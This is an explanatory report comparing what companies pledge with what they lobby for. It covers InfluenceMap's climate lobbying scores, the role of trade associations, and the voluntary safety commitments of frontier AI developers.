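# The gap between what companies pledge and what they lobby for, on climate and on AI

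## Pledges, lobbying and how they come apart

Many large companies make public promises about a social problem and also lobby on laws that address it. The pledge-lobbying gap is the difference between the policies a company's promises imply it should support and the policies that the company, and the groups it pays to represent it, lobby for. Most efforts to measure this gap so far have focused on climate change, where the think tank InfluenceMap has scored corporate lobbying since 2015. The question of whether lobbying matches pledges now also comes up for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

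Stellantis, which makes Fiat, Peugeot and Jeep cars, has a target of net-zero emissions by 2038. According to InfluenceMap's *Net Zero Greenwash* (2023), the company opposed the European Union's proposal to cut CO2 emissions from new cars and vans by 100% by 2035 and pressed for weaker greenhouse gas standards for light vehicles in the United States.

OpenAI promised the White House in July 2023 that it would test its most powerful models for dangerous capabilities, internally and with outsiders. In August 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and follow them.

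### Terms

A pledge is a public, voluntary commitment by a company, such as a net-zero target or a promise to test AI models before release. No regulator enforces a pledge as such, but a pledge can still carry legal risk. InfluenceMap notes that lawsuits have begun to target apparent conflicts between companies' net-zero targets and their operations.

Policy engagement is everything a company does to influence public policy, from consultation responses and meetings to advertising and campaign money. InfluenceMap takes its definition from a 2013 United Nations guide, which also includes social media, public relations and research sponsorship. People commonly call all of this "lobbying", but disclosure laws often define that term more narrowly, based on contacts with officials.

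A company engages directly when it acts itself, for instance when its chief executive writes to a minister, and indirectly when other groups act on its behalf. The most important of these groups are trade associations, which companies join and fund to represent their shared interests to governments. A company can stay silent on a bill while its membership dues help pay for the campaign against it, so a record of direct engagement alone may leave out much of the lobbying.

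### Climate pledges and the UN rule on lobbying

A company with a net-zero target promises to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by a certain date and to remove as much from the atmosphere as it still emits. In the Forbes 2000, a ranking of the world's largest public companies, the number with some form of net-zero target rose from 417 in 2021 to 929 in 2023.

Climate pledges are usually short, and their wording varies. ExxonMobil and Chevron pledge "net zero by 2050", and Nippon Steel pledges "carbon neutral by 2050". For its 2023 study, InfluenceMap accepted ten such labels, including "climate positive", "zero carbon" and "1.5°C", and excluded emissions-reduction targets that name no end state. Of the 293 companies it examined, 79% had a commitment of this kind but no net-zero target set through the Science Based Targets initiative, an organization that verifies corporate targets. Another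 8% had a target set through the initiative, and 13% had no net-zero or similar target.

A target such as "net zero by 2050" covers a company's own emissions. It doesn't include a position on policies like a carbon tax or a vehicle standard, so the company could fairly say that it had never promised to back any particular law.

The UN's High-Level Expert Group linked net-zero pledges to lobbying. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, set up the group in March 2022 to decide what makes a net-zero commitment by a company, city or region credible. After more than 40 consultations, it published its report, *Integrity Matters*, at the COP27 climate summit that November. Its chair, the former Canadian environment minister Catherine McKenna, wrote that companies, cities and regions "cannot lobby to undermine ambitious government climate policies either directly or through trade associations".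 The main recommendation asks companies to align all their external policy work, including association memberships, with halving global emissions by 2030 and reaching net-zero CO2 by 2050. The group said this meant "lobbying for positive climate action and not lobbying against it".

The more detailed recommendations are that companies should disclose which associations they belong to and encourage those associations to advocate for climate action. They should have an escalation plan for associations that refuse, with leaving as the last step. They should also list the specific policies, including carbon pricing, that they would need to cut their emissions in line with 1.5°C of warming, and estimate the reductions those policies would make possible.

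With these recommendations the expert group made lobbying part of the net-zero pledge itself. InfluenceMap could then compare a company's target with its lobbying record and treat a mismatch as a fault in the pledge. On that basis it rated 58% of the companies it assessed at risk of "net zero greenwash". The standard's weakness is that it is guidance the companies did not sign, and hundreds of them had set their targets before it existed. McKenna's answer, in a comment that InfluenceMap published with its findings, was that companies lobbying against climate action have commitments that are "simply not credible". A company that reads its own target narrowly can dispute that judgment about what a sincere pledge requires.

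### What AI companies have pledged

Voluntary pledges matter more in AI than in climate policy because less law governs AI. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, classes the frontier laboratories' commitments as self-governance and calls them the mechanism that operates in practice for the most capable systems.

The earliest major set of AI pledges dates from July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple followed in July 2024. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the companies promised to red-team their models (deliberately attack them to find dangerous behavior), with attention to chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks and to societal harms. They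 also promised to share information about risks with one another and with governments, to protect their model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, and to reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities. The remaining commitments cover labeling AI-generated content, public reporting, research on societal risks, and work on large problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of the pledges' wording is firm and some is loose, such as "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research". Their scope is also narrow, since the July text applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, and the September text only to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

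Wang and colleagues broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt, and scored the 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The scores measure whether companies showed that they had done what they promised. None of the indicators concerns lobbying, so OpenAI's high score is consistent with its opposition to SB 1047. The companies did not promise to support regulation, though they evidently expected it. The clause that comes closest to legislation says that they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

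In May 2024, around the time of an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and others joined later. These promises were more demanding. Each company promised to define thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework explaining how it would stay below them. If it could not keep the risks below those thresholds, it committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The signatories also agreed to explain what part, if any, governments and other outsiders play in their risk assessments, but they accepted no rule about their own lobbying.

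A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, before the Seoul summit, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024. Most frameworks are conditional. If tests show that a model could give substantial help to someone building a biological weapon, for example, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. In the October 2024 edition of its policy, Anthropic committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. A company can rewrite its framework at any time, so any comparison with its lobbying has to use the edition in force when it lobbied.

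The same Anthropic edition contains the closest thing to a lobbying clause in these documents. Anthropic promises to invest heavily in making the case for regulation to the US government if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and Anthropic lowers its own safeguards in response. The promise does not limit what Anthropic may oppose in other circumstances, and it does not cover trade associations.

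The most recent pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that formalizes self-regulation as Washington's response to a run of AI safety failures. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Pledges need to be compared company by company because the signatories change. Microsoft was among the first signatories in 2023, but its chief executive attended the 2026 meeting without signing, while xAI signed the accord and was not part of the 2023 group.

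Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of the accord's text. Each company is to "implement robust internal controls to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models", where alignment means roughly whether a model does what its developers intend. An internal team checks that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses them, and a board committee receives the reports and ensures problems are fixed. None of these four layers covers lobbying. On legislation, the signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps", and that they would carry them out whether or not the law required it. A company could therefore campaign against a bill that codified all four layers without breaking any of these commitments.

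No AI pledge in this group has an equivalent of the *Integrity Matters* recommendation. The signatories did not promise to align their lobbying with their safety commitments, to disclose or discipline their trade associations, or to name the laws they would need to keep their word. Anyone claiming a gap between an AI company's pledge and its lobbying therefore has to use the content of the pledge to argue what position the company should take on a law. The UN group had already taken that step for climate.

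### Four explanations of a gap

When a company lobbies against a rule that would require much the same thing it has promised, there are at least four possible explanations, and more than one can apply to the same company.

The pledge may be cheap talk, the economists' term for a message that neither burdens nor binds its sender. Executives who set a target for 2050 will have retired long before it falls due. Wang and colleagues point out that voluntary measures carry no penalty for noncompliance, and a public commitment can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. On this account, the company pledges to gain goodwill or to persuade governments that legislation is unnecessary, and its lobbying shows what it really wants.

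Another possibility is that the company means the pledge but will act only if its rivals must act too. Suppose a precaution costs a firm 10, brings it 20 in public trust and avoided disasters if the whole industry adopts it, and costs it a further 15 in lost business if a competitor skips it. If both firms take the precaution, each comes out 10 ahead. If only one takes it, that firm loses 25. If neither does, both stay at zero. Such a firm would gain from a law that binds everyone but lose from one that binds it alone. It may therefore sincerely endorse the goal, do little about it alone, and fight any rule that doesn't cover competitors in other states or countries. Some safety frameworks explicitly include this kind of condition. In the April 2025 edition of its framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable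 safeguards.

A company may also accept a goal but oppose a particular policy for reaching it. Net zero is compatible with carbon taxes, emissions trading, technical standards and subsidies, which spread the costs very differently. Nippon Steel, which has a target of carbon neutrality by 2050, opposed a carbon tax in Japan in 2022. A steelmaker might do that because it does not intend to decarbonize, or because it would rather receive public money for new furnaces than pay a tax on its old ones. The choice of policy is even less settled for AI. An AI developer may favor a national law over a patchwork of state laws, or reporting duties over legal liability. At the signing of the accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the technology had "very real risks" but that the mechanism for addressing them was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump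 says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The UN group's request that companies list the policies they need is relevant here because a company that has named its preferred policy can point to it when it opposes a different one.

Finally, the opposition may come from a trade association that speaks for its most reluctant members. Associations often look for broad agreement before they take a position, and the members with the most to lose from a rule have the strongest reason to shape that position. Other members may disagree but stay because they joined for help with tax, trade or technical standards and regard climate or AI safety as a side issue. The association's lobbying can then contradict a company's pledge even though nobody at the company chose that position. This can explain what an association does, but not a letter that the company sent under its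 own name.

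## How InfluenceMap scores a company's own climate lobbying

InfluenceMap scores companies' climate lobbying in a database called LobbyMap. Its analysts collect public evidence of what a company has told governments and the public about climate policy, and they score each piece as supportive or opposed. The Organization Score is a weighted average of those scores. It runs from 0 to 100 and covers only what the company does directly. A separate Relationship Score covers its trade associations.

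InfluenceMap's database covers 1,000 companies and 330 industry associations, according to its entry page, *LobbyMap Data*. The think tank's methodology page gives the same figures in one passage, but another passage has an older count of about 600 companies and 300 industry groups, from September 2024. InfluenceMap was aiming for 1,000 companies in 2025, and its July 2025 briefing for investors, *Disclosure on Corporate Climate Policy Engagement*, refers to more than 1,000.

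To choose these companies, InfluenceMap starts with the largest firms in the Forbes 2000 and favors industries that matter most to the energy transition, such as energy, transport, steel, cement and agriculture. It has concentrated on companies in Canada, the United States, Europe, South Korea, Japan and Australia. An average across the database therefore describes big companies in rich countries, many of them heavy emitters, and is a poor guide to business in general.

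### The matrix

InfluenceMap scores each company on a grid whose columns are sources of evidence and whose rows are questions about policy. Morio and Manning counted seven columns and 13 rows, or 91 cells, in *An NLP Benchmark Dataset for Assessing Corporate Climate Policy Engagement*, a 2023 project that turned part of LobbyMap into training data for language models.

The columns are the sources of evidence: the company's website, its social media, its answers to the environmental disclosure system CDP, its direct submissions to governments, media reports, statements by its chief executive or chair, and its financial disclosures. The government column includes comments on proposed rules and documents InfluenceMap obtains through freedom of information requests. A source has to be public and reliable, and ideally exist for every company in the database. InfluenceMap doesn't need the companies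 to cooperate. It cites academic research that found voluntary sustainability reports somewhat misleading on sensitive subjects such as lobbying, so it doesn't rely on what companies choose to report about themselves.

Four of the 13 rows are broad, covering whether the company communicates climate science clearly, supports a response in line with that science, accepts the need for regulation, and backs the UN climate process. Seven more cover types of policy: carbon taxes, emissions trading, energy efficiency, renewable energy, the shift away from fossil fuels, greenhouse gas standards, and the protection of land that stores carbon. The last two cover how open the company is about its own lobbying and about its trade associations. InfluenceMap scores banks and other financial firms on a different set of rows, covering topics such as disclosure rules and investors' duties.

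A cell holds all the evidence from one source on one question. If a carmaker comments on a proposed vehicle emissions standard, the comment goes in the government column, in the row on greenhouse gas standards. If its chief executive gives a speech about the same proposal, the speech goes in the same row under management statements. Readers can open a cell online to see the passage the analyst scored, a short explanation of the score, and a link to the source. InfluenceMap says it assesses more than 30,000 items a year. It updates the most active companies weekly and the less active ones once a year, according to its *Comments and Questions*.

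### Scoring each item from −2 to +2

An analyst compares each item with a policy benchmark, an outside standard for what counts as support or opposition. The benchmark is either a finding of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, or a government's own proposal. The analyst then gives the item one of five scores.

| Score | Compared with IPCC findings | Compared with a government proposal |
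|---|---|---|
| +2 | Detailed position in line with the findings | Strong support, or a call to make the policy stronger |
| +1 | Broadly in line | General support |
| 0 | Unclear | Unclear |
| −1 | Appears out of line | Lack of support, or support with conditions that would weaken the policy |
| −2 | Contradicts the findings | Opposition |

In *Automated Evidence Extraction and Scoring for Corporate Climate Policy Engagement*, Kolli, Vaghefi and colleagues (2025) used InfluenceMap data to test how much of this job software could do. Their instructions to the language model include scored passages that show how the scale works. On the question about moving away from fossil fuels, a call for the EU to end coal use around 2030, natural gas in the mid-2030s and oil by 2040 scored +2. An energy company that wanted society to phase out all three "as soon as possible" scored +1, because it endorsed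 the same goal without dates or policies. A speaker who accepted that North Sea production would decline but wanted Britain to keep using its own oil and gas during a "managed transition" scored 0. A statement that the US government and its allies should strongly support continued oil and gas development scored −2.

The −1 category matters because companies often give conditional support to a policy they dislike. In an older scoring guide, InfluenceMap gave −1 to a company that backed emissions trading but asked for exceptions that outweighed its support. It gave 0 to a company that backed renewable energy legislation on condition that the government reviewed it every year, and −2 to legal action against renewable energy subsidies. An analyst choosing between 0 and −1 has to judge how much a condition would damage the policy, and competent analysts could disagree.

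### Where the benchmarks come from

InfluenceMap now scores most evidence against the IPCC benchmarks by default. Analysts use them for general statements, such as a company's view of the role of gas in future energy supply, and for policies that no government has formally proposed. To write a benchmark, the think tank looks for conclusions that hold across many scenarios for limiting warming. The IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions drew on more than 1,500 scenarios. InfluenceMap prefers findings that fit the 1.5°C goal with little or no overshoot and, among those, relies most on the ones the IPCC is most confident in.

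When a company comments on a specific government proposal, the proposal itself becomes the benchmark if it meets these conditions:

- The government has clearly set out the proposal, and the body behind it is responsible for delivering the country's climate plan under the Paris Agreement.
- The proposal is still close to its original intent, and industry lobbying has not already significantly changed it.
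- The government remains a party to the Paris Agreement.
- The proposal does not clearly conflict with IPCC guidance.

Without the condition about industry influence, a company could lobby to weaken a proposal and then earn points for supporting the weaker version. For example, carmakers might persuade a ministry to reduce a proposed 50% emissions cut to 30%, then welcome the new target. But someone has to decide when lobbying has changed a proposal "significantly". InfluenceMap says that its research does not measure the effect of a single company or association on a policy decision, but this condition requires a rough judgment about the effect of industry as a whole.

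The Paris condition excludes proposals from governments that have given up on the goal as a standard for scoring. InfluenceMap gives the US Environmental Protection Agency as of November 2019 as an example. Kolli and colleagues reproduce a passage in which the coal company Peabody supported the Affordable Clean Energy rule, a proposed replacement for the Clean Power Plan, partly because the rule confined the required improvements to existing power plants. The passage scored −2. If analysts had treated every government proposal as the standard, it would have received a positive score.

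InfluenceMap describes its method as "policy neutral" because the standards come from outside the organization. This limits how much an analyst's preferences can affect a score. But the IPCC calls its assessments "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", so InfluenceMap still has to turn general findings into a test of whether a particular lobbying position counts as support. InfluenceMap also chooses to favor the most ambitious pathways, which is defensible for a measure of support for the 1.5°C goal. It publishes its IPCC benchmarks in a searchable database, where companies can comment on them.

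InfluenceMap has also shifted the balance between its two benchmarks toward IPCC findings since 2015, as the panel's guidance became more detailed. A company's score could therefore change partly because the standard did, which makes scores harder to compare over long periods.

*Demystifying InfluenceMap*, by Future 500, a nonprofit consultancy that advises companies, points out that a company that sincerely disagrees with the IPCC's conclusions about policy may be able to do little to improve its rating. This limits what the score means, but it isn't a mistake in the scoring. A low score is evidence that a company lobbies against policies in line with the 1.5°C goal, but it doesn't show that the company is indifferent to climate change. The separate rows help a little, because a steelmaker that opposes a carbon tax but supports strong renewable energy targets loses points in one row and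 gains them in another.

### From cell scores to the Organization Score

Analysts rate the importance of each item from 0 to 10, relative to other evidence from the same source on the same issue. A detailed exchange with policymakers gets a higher rating than a general statement with little potential impact. The software then combines the items in a cell, giving more weight to important and recent ones. Evidence counts for up to five years, but evidence older than three years has little influence on the result.

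InfluenceMap also weights the cells differently. Government submissions and management statements count the most, and questions about specific policies count more than broad ones. The weights vary by industry. For carmakers, the row on greenhouse gas standards counts for more because it includes vehicle emissions rules.

The Organization Score is 0 for full opposition and 100 for full support. The methodology page doesn't include the formula that converts the −2 to +2 scale into this range. The simplest conversion is linear:

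Score = 25 × (weighted mean + 2)

This conversion turns a mean of −2 into 0, a mean of 0 into 50, and a mean of +2 into 100. InfluenceMap's older guide instead divided a company's total points by the maximum possible, so 71 points out of 186 gave 38%. The same 71 points, spread over 93 equally weighted cells, would give 69 on the linear scale. The older formula would give a negative score to any company with more negative points than positive ones, which doesn't fit a scale that starts at 0. The linear conversion is a reasonable approximation, but it is still an assumption.

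InfluenceMap reads scores above 75 as broad support for policy in line with the Paris Agreement, scores from 50 to 75 as mixed engagement, and scores below 50 as growing misalignment. Its *About our Scores* adds that scores below 25 indicate "material and significant opposition".

Companies also receive a letter grade, called a performance band. The 16 bands run in five-point steps from A+ (95 to 100) down to E− (25 to 30), with F for anything below 25. A trade association's grade depends only on its Organization Score, but a company's also depends on its Relationship Score, so two companies with the same record of direct lobbying can have different grades.

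### Engagement intensity

Two companies can both score 40 even if one has made a few lukewarm statements and the other has campaigned for years. InfluenceMap tells them apart with engagement intensity, a separate measure of how actively a company lobbies on climate policy, whichever side it takes.

Each item receives an intensity value that depends on its score, importance and age, and on whether an analyst has flagged it as an especially significant act of support or opposition. The software adds up the values in each cell, then takes a weighted sum of the cell totals, whereas the Organization Score is an average. If a company sends ten similar letters against a bill instead of one, its average position stays about the same, but its intensity rises.

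The intensity scale runs from 0 to 100. InfluenceMap considers a company above 25 highly active or strategic, which usually means it lobbies through several channels on a range of policies. It considers a company above 12 active, and engagement below 12 relatively limited. A company with an intensity below 5 gets no Organization Score, and its profile shows "n/a". Companies between 5 and 12 get a score, but it is based on less activity, so a few new pieces of evidence could change it considerably.

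Intensity measures the lobbying that analysts found. A low figure can mean that a company rarely lobbies on climate, or that it lobbies where the public can't see.

### What happens when evidence is missing

Analysts mark a cell "not applicable" when the organization doesn't have that kind of source. A trade association, for example, has no CDP response. If a source could contain evidence but a search finds none, they mark the cell "not scored". In both cases the software divides the empty cell's weight equally among the other cells in the same row. The weights still add up to 100%, and InfluenceMap says the missing information therefore has "no net impact" on the company's main scores.

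An illustrative example with invented numbers shows where this claim fails. Suppose the row on carbon taxes contains only two pieces of evidence. In a response to a government consultation, the company opposed a carbon tax, which scores −2 and carries a weight of 0.7. In a social media post, it said that it supported carbon pricing in general, which scores +1 and carries a weight of 0.3. The weighted mean is:

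0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × (+1) = −1.1

On the linear scale, that is 25 × (−1.1 + 2) = 22.5.

Now suppose the government never published the consultation response and nobody obtained it. The cell is then "not scored", and its weight moves to the social media post. The mean becomes +1, so the score becomes 25 × (1 + 2) = 75. The company did the same things in both cases, but its score on this question has risen from the range of significant opposition to the edge of broad support.

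With two cells, losing one changes the company's score by 25 times the missing cell's weight times the difference between the remaining cell's score and the missing one's. Here that is 25 × 0.7 × 3, or 52.5 points. The company's score stays the same only if the missing evidence would have scored the same as the evidence analysts found. So InfluenceMap is right that an empty cell doesn't automatically count against a company, but wrong if it means that missing evidence can't change the result.

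InfluenceMap defends the rule by arguing that a company's score should not suffer because it stayed out of debates over policies that don't affect it. That is a good reason to ignore cells that don't apply, but a weaker one for ignoring cells where evidence may exist and nobody has found it. The software treats both kinds of cell the same way.

The effect on a whole Organization Score is usually smaller than in the example, because each row is only part of the total. If the carbon tax row carried 10% of the overall weight, the missing response would raise the company's score by about 5 points, or one letter band if its Relationship Score had no effect. But missing evidence can affect many rows at once. If a country doesn't publish consultation responses, the government column may be nearly empty for every question. If every row followed the pattern in the example, the company's whole score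 would rise by 52.5 points.

Dividing an empty cell's weight equally also makes weaker sources count for more relative to stronger ones. Suppose three cells have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is empty. The other two each gain 0.25, so their weights become 0.55 and 0.45. The stronger source now counts for about 1.2 times as much as the weaker one, down from 1.5 times.

Missing evidence may make companies look better than they are. Companies choose what to put on their websites and have an interest in looking good there, while a technical submission to a ministry has a much smaller audience. Morio and Manning found that the scores in their data leaned positive, and suggested that concern for reputation might explain this. The most common source in that data was the company website. This evidence is only suggestive, because they did not compare the same company's scores across public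 and less visible sources. Missing evidence can also make a company look worse than it is, since a company that privately urged a government to adopt a stricter rule would get no credit if the letter stayed secret.

InfluenceMap could measure the problem with data it already has, by taking companies with full records of government submissions and recalculating their scores without those submissions. If the scores rose on average, the size of the rise would indicate how much the scores of companies in countries that publish less may be inflated.

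A company's engagement intensity gives partial warning of missing evidence, because leaving out a strongly worded submission lowers it. If it falls below 5, the company gets no Organization Score. But a company with many public statements can stay well above 5 even when its most important lobbying is missing from the record.

### Lobbying that the public record leaves out

InfluenceMap acknowledges that public sources might not show the full extent of corporate lobbying. LobbyMap does not include private meetings or undisclosed payments, except that minutes of meetings with officials count as evidence when freedom of information requests produce them, as they sometimes do. InfluenceMap has also considered adding lobbying registers and paid online advertising as sources.

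The amount of public evidence varies by jurisdiction. Comments on US federal rules often appear on regulations.gov, while other jurisdictions publish less. Before InfluenceMap expands into a new region, it checks what data are available and adapts its method. This helps but can't replace records that a government doesn't release, so comparing companies in different countries requires more caution than comparing two companies that commented on the same rule.

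The method also doesn't measure whether lobbying worked. A company with a score of 20 and a high intensity pushed hard against climate policy, but the policy may have passed unchanged. The score doesn't cover how the company arrived at its position internally or how much it emits. InfluenceMap leaves out emissions because many other researchers already study corporate climate performance.

### How much depends on the analyst

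InfluenceMap says it designed the system to produce identical results whoever does the scoring. Researchers usually check such a claim by having two analysts score the same items independently and reporting how often they agree. Morio and Manning noted that no such study existed for the data they used, so they could not tell how much experts would agree. They also wrote that the analysts followed an established methodology but that "the specific process is unknown" and might contain unseen biases. Kolli and colleagues described the work as still largely manual and "susceptible to human error".

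Experiments with language models provide some indirect evidence of how often human analysts might disagree on a score. Kolli and colleagues gave a model the same passages that the analysts had selected and asked it for a score. In the test of their best overall system, the model matched the analysts' exact score 34.5% of the time, and its score was on the same side of zero and within one point 67.3% of the time. This doesn't show that human analysts would disagree as often, because the model was small, with about 4 billion parameters, and a more capable one might do much better. Morio and Manning, using older models, found that a frequent error was labeling a passage "supporting" when the analyst had chosen "no position or mixed position". People may find that distinction hard too, but this would have to be tested with people.

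How much analysts disagree matters less than whether their errors lean in one direction. Suppose a company has 200 equally weighted items, and analysts score every one of them wrong by a single step, as often too high as too low. The errors would mostly cancel, and the final score would typically be off by about 2 points on the linear scale. If analysts were instead one step too harsh on every item, the score would fall by 25 points. Collecting hundreds of items therefore reduces the effect of random errors, but not of a shared tendency to read ambiguous statements harshly or generously.

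InfluenceMap responds to concerns about judgment mainly by saying that its analysts follow strict protocols and compare each item with an external standard. Its older guide also describes guidelines that explain what each score means for a particular question and source. These rules should make scoring more consistent, but without a study of how often analysts agree, nobody outside the organization can say by how much.

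InfluenceMap also lets anyone look up the passage behind a score and dispute it. *The LobbyMap Methodology Portal* has a form for comments on the method, and the think tank reports more than 500 direct exchanges a year with over 200 companies and associations about its scores and analysis. This openness is an advantage over ratings that publish only a final number, particularly because InfluenceMap depends on philanthropic funding and has to persuade companies that it is impartial. However, it probably works better for correcting scores that are too low than scores that are too high, because companies have little reason to report an error in their favor.

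## How trade associations enter the climate score

The Relationship Score, InfluenceMap's measure of a company's indirect lobbying, averages the climate positions of the associations the company belongs to. An association counts for more if it is powerful or if the company has close ties to it.

### Why companies lobby through associations

Members of an association share the cost of lobbyists, lawyers and research. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the national trade association of the US oil and gas industry, spent about $4 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, according to Transparency International US's *How Fossil Fuel Industry Influence Continues to Erode US Climate Policy* (2025). It also spent about $7 million on campaign contributions in the 2024 election cycle, while six of its large members together gave more than $30 million through their own political operations.

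Associations also offer technical knowledge of their industry, and InfluenceMap says they often have far more of it than civil society groups or public institutions do. This knowledge is most useful when a law is being drafted. In Truthout's *Industrial Firms Are Using Trade Associations to Oppose Climate Policy*, InfluenceMap's Edward Collins said that lobbyists in Europe tend to focus on the small print, and that they weaken much legislation this way without the public noticing.

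An association can also claim to speak for a whole sector and the jobs in it. In August 2025, the US Environmental Protection Agency held a hearing on its plan to repeal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. InfluenceMap recorded that the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, whose members include Ford, General Motors, Stellantis and BMW, called the existing standards "unachievable". If a single carmaker had said this, officials could have asked whether its rivals were complying.

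Associations sometimes claim more support than they have. In early 2026, industry groups sent EU leaders a letter attacking the EU's carbon price "on behalf of" about 1,300 signatories. Some of those firms denied backing the letter's demands, according to Politico's *Big EU lobby groups exaggerated industry support for attack on carbon price* (2026).

Finally, an association lets a company oppose a popular measure without doing so publicly. In the Truthout article, a campaigner from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group critical of business lobbying, calls associations "a convenient front". It is hard to establish how often companies join for this reason, because those that do would have no reason to admit it.

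### How reluctant members can set the position

An association's decision rules affect whose view it represents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government proposes a carbon price. Seven of an association's ten members would each gain $1 million a year from it, and the other three would each lose $2 million a year. As a group, the members would gain a net $1 million a year, and a majority vote would put the association in favor.

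Under a consensus rule, any of the three losers can block support for the carbon price and any of the seven winners can block opposition to it, so the association stays silent. But members can trade. If the seven care more about a tax cut worth $3 million to each of them, they may let the association fight the carbon price in return for help with the tax campaign. Each would give up $1 million to gain $3 million, and the association would lobby against a policy that would benefit most of its members.

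The campaigner in the Truthout article said companies sometimes had to accept other members' strong demands to get their trade association to take up their own concerns, and he called the result a "race to the bottom". This is an outsider's account, and associations rarely publish how their members bargain or vote. There is more evidence about the positions associations adopt.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a federation of businesses from every sector, is the best-documented example. *The U.S. Chamber's Climate Policy Engagement, February 2023* (2023), by the think tank InfluenceMap, found that the Chamber's climate lobbying resembled that of its fossil fuel members, and was in some cases more negative, although many members in other sectors had far better records. A year earlier, InfluenceMap's *The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and Climate Policy* (2022) had found no material improvement in the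 Chamber's lobbying over five years, despite friendlier public messaging. BusinessGreen's *Are green businesses being undermined by industry lobby groups* describes European associations that similarly tried to weaken climate policies while their members asked for more action.

Trading between members would produce this pattern, but other causes are possible. InfluenceMap scores large companies, while the Chamber also speaks for smaller firms whose views on climate policy may be closer to the Chamber's. Money could also matter. A commentary in Trellis pointed out that the oil industry kept funding the Chamber while other members moved toward supporting climate policy.

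Associations' arguments may also help them hold a divided membership together. The Brown University Climate and Development Lab found that US business associations lobbying on climate bills most often argued that the policies would raise costs or hurt the economy, and almost never denied climate change. A company that accepts climate science can go along with an argument about costs more easily than with one that disputes the science.

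### Calculating the Relationship Score

InfluenceMap's analysts first give each association its own Organization Score, using the same method as for companies. They then rate the strength of each company's tie to the association from 1 to 10. A company has a stronger tie if the association has few members, if the company sits on its board or a key committee, or if its senior executives hold posts there. The tie is very strong if the company's chief executive chairs the association. In an example from InfluenceMap's older scoring guide, an association has 2,000 members, ten of them on its executive committee. Those ten members' ties are rated 8, and ordinary members' ties are rated 3.

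InfluenceMap rates a company's tie to a trade association as weaker if the company clearly states that it disagrees with the association's position on climate change.

InfluenceMap also rates each association's power in its jurisdiction from 0 to 10. It considers the association's size and the importance of the companies or sectors it represents, and surveys businesspeople, policymakers and civil society groups about the association's political influence. The rating therefore measures reputation more than effect, and an association may win less often than its reputation suggests.

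To see how the ratings could work together, take a company that belongs to two associations. Association A scores 30 on climate policy, with a tie of 8 and a power of 9. Association B scores 80, with a tie of 4 and a power of 3. One way to weight each score is to multiply tie by power:

Weight of A = 8 × 9 = 72

Weight of B = 4 × 3 = 12

Relationship Score = (30 × 72 + 80 × 12) / (72 + 12) = 3,120 / 84 ≈ 37

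A simple average of 30 and 80 would be 55. The company's score is 18 points lower because the association that opposes climate policy is more powerful than the other and has closer ties to the company.

This multiplication rule is an illustration. InfluenceMap's current methodology page lists the factors but gives no formula for combining them. The think tank also supplies the score to Climate Action 100+, an investor initiative that presses large emitters to act on climate change, and explains the score for that initiative in two method documents, InfluenceMap (2022) and InfluenceMap (2024). Both confirm that a board seat raises an association's weight and that publicly acknowledged disagreement lowers it. Neither gives the formula, and both describe the platform that calculates the scores as proprietary.

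The older scoring guide has a worked example with six associations and a final score of 48%. Weighting each association by its tie multiplied by its power gives 48.5, and weighting by tie alone gives 48.1, so the total doesn't show which rule InfluenceMap used. According to the guide's text, the calculation takes power into account, but four of the six subtotals in its table equal the association's score multiplied by the tie, with no adjustment for power. The choice of rule can make a large difference. In the example of associations A and B, weighting by tie alone would give the company 47 instead of 37.

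The guide is clearer about how the Relationship Score affects a company's letter grade:

Overall rating = Organization Score × (1 − W) + Relationship Score × W

W is a number between 0 and 1. It depends on the strength of the company's ties to its trade associations, the power of those associations and how many of them InfluenceMap has on record, so that one or two memberships don't dominate the grade.

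The score covers indirect lobbying through trade associations but not through think tanks or lobbying consultancies, because many think tanks and consultancies disclose too little about who pays them. InfluenceMap also warns that its database may not include every association a company has joined. Its listed factors for the strength of a company's tie to an association do not include the size of the company's payments, although a large contribution surely suggests a close relationship.

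### Microsoft, Shell and their associations

The table shows the scores of two companies and two associations from their LobbyMap profiles, whose written summaries date from 2024 and 2025.

| | Organization Score | Relationship Score | Engagement intensity | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 79 | 63 | 30 | B− |
| Shell | 60 | 54 | 54 | C− |
| US Chamber of Commerce | 31 | does not apply | 27 | E |
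| American Petroleum Institute | 27 | does not apply | 44 | E− |

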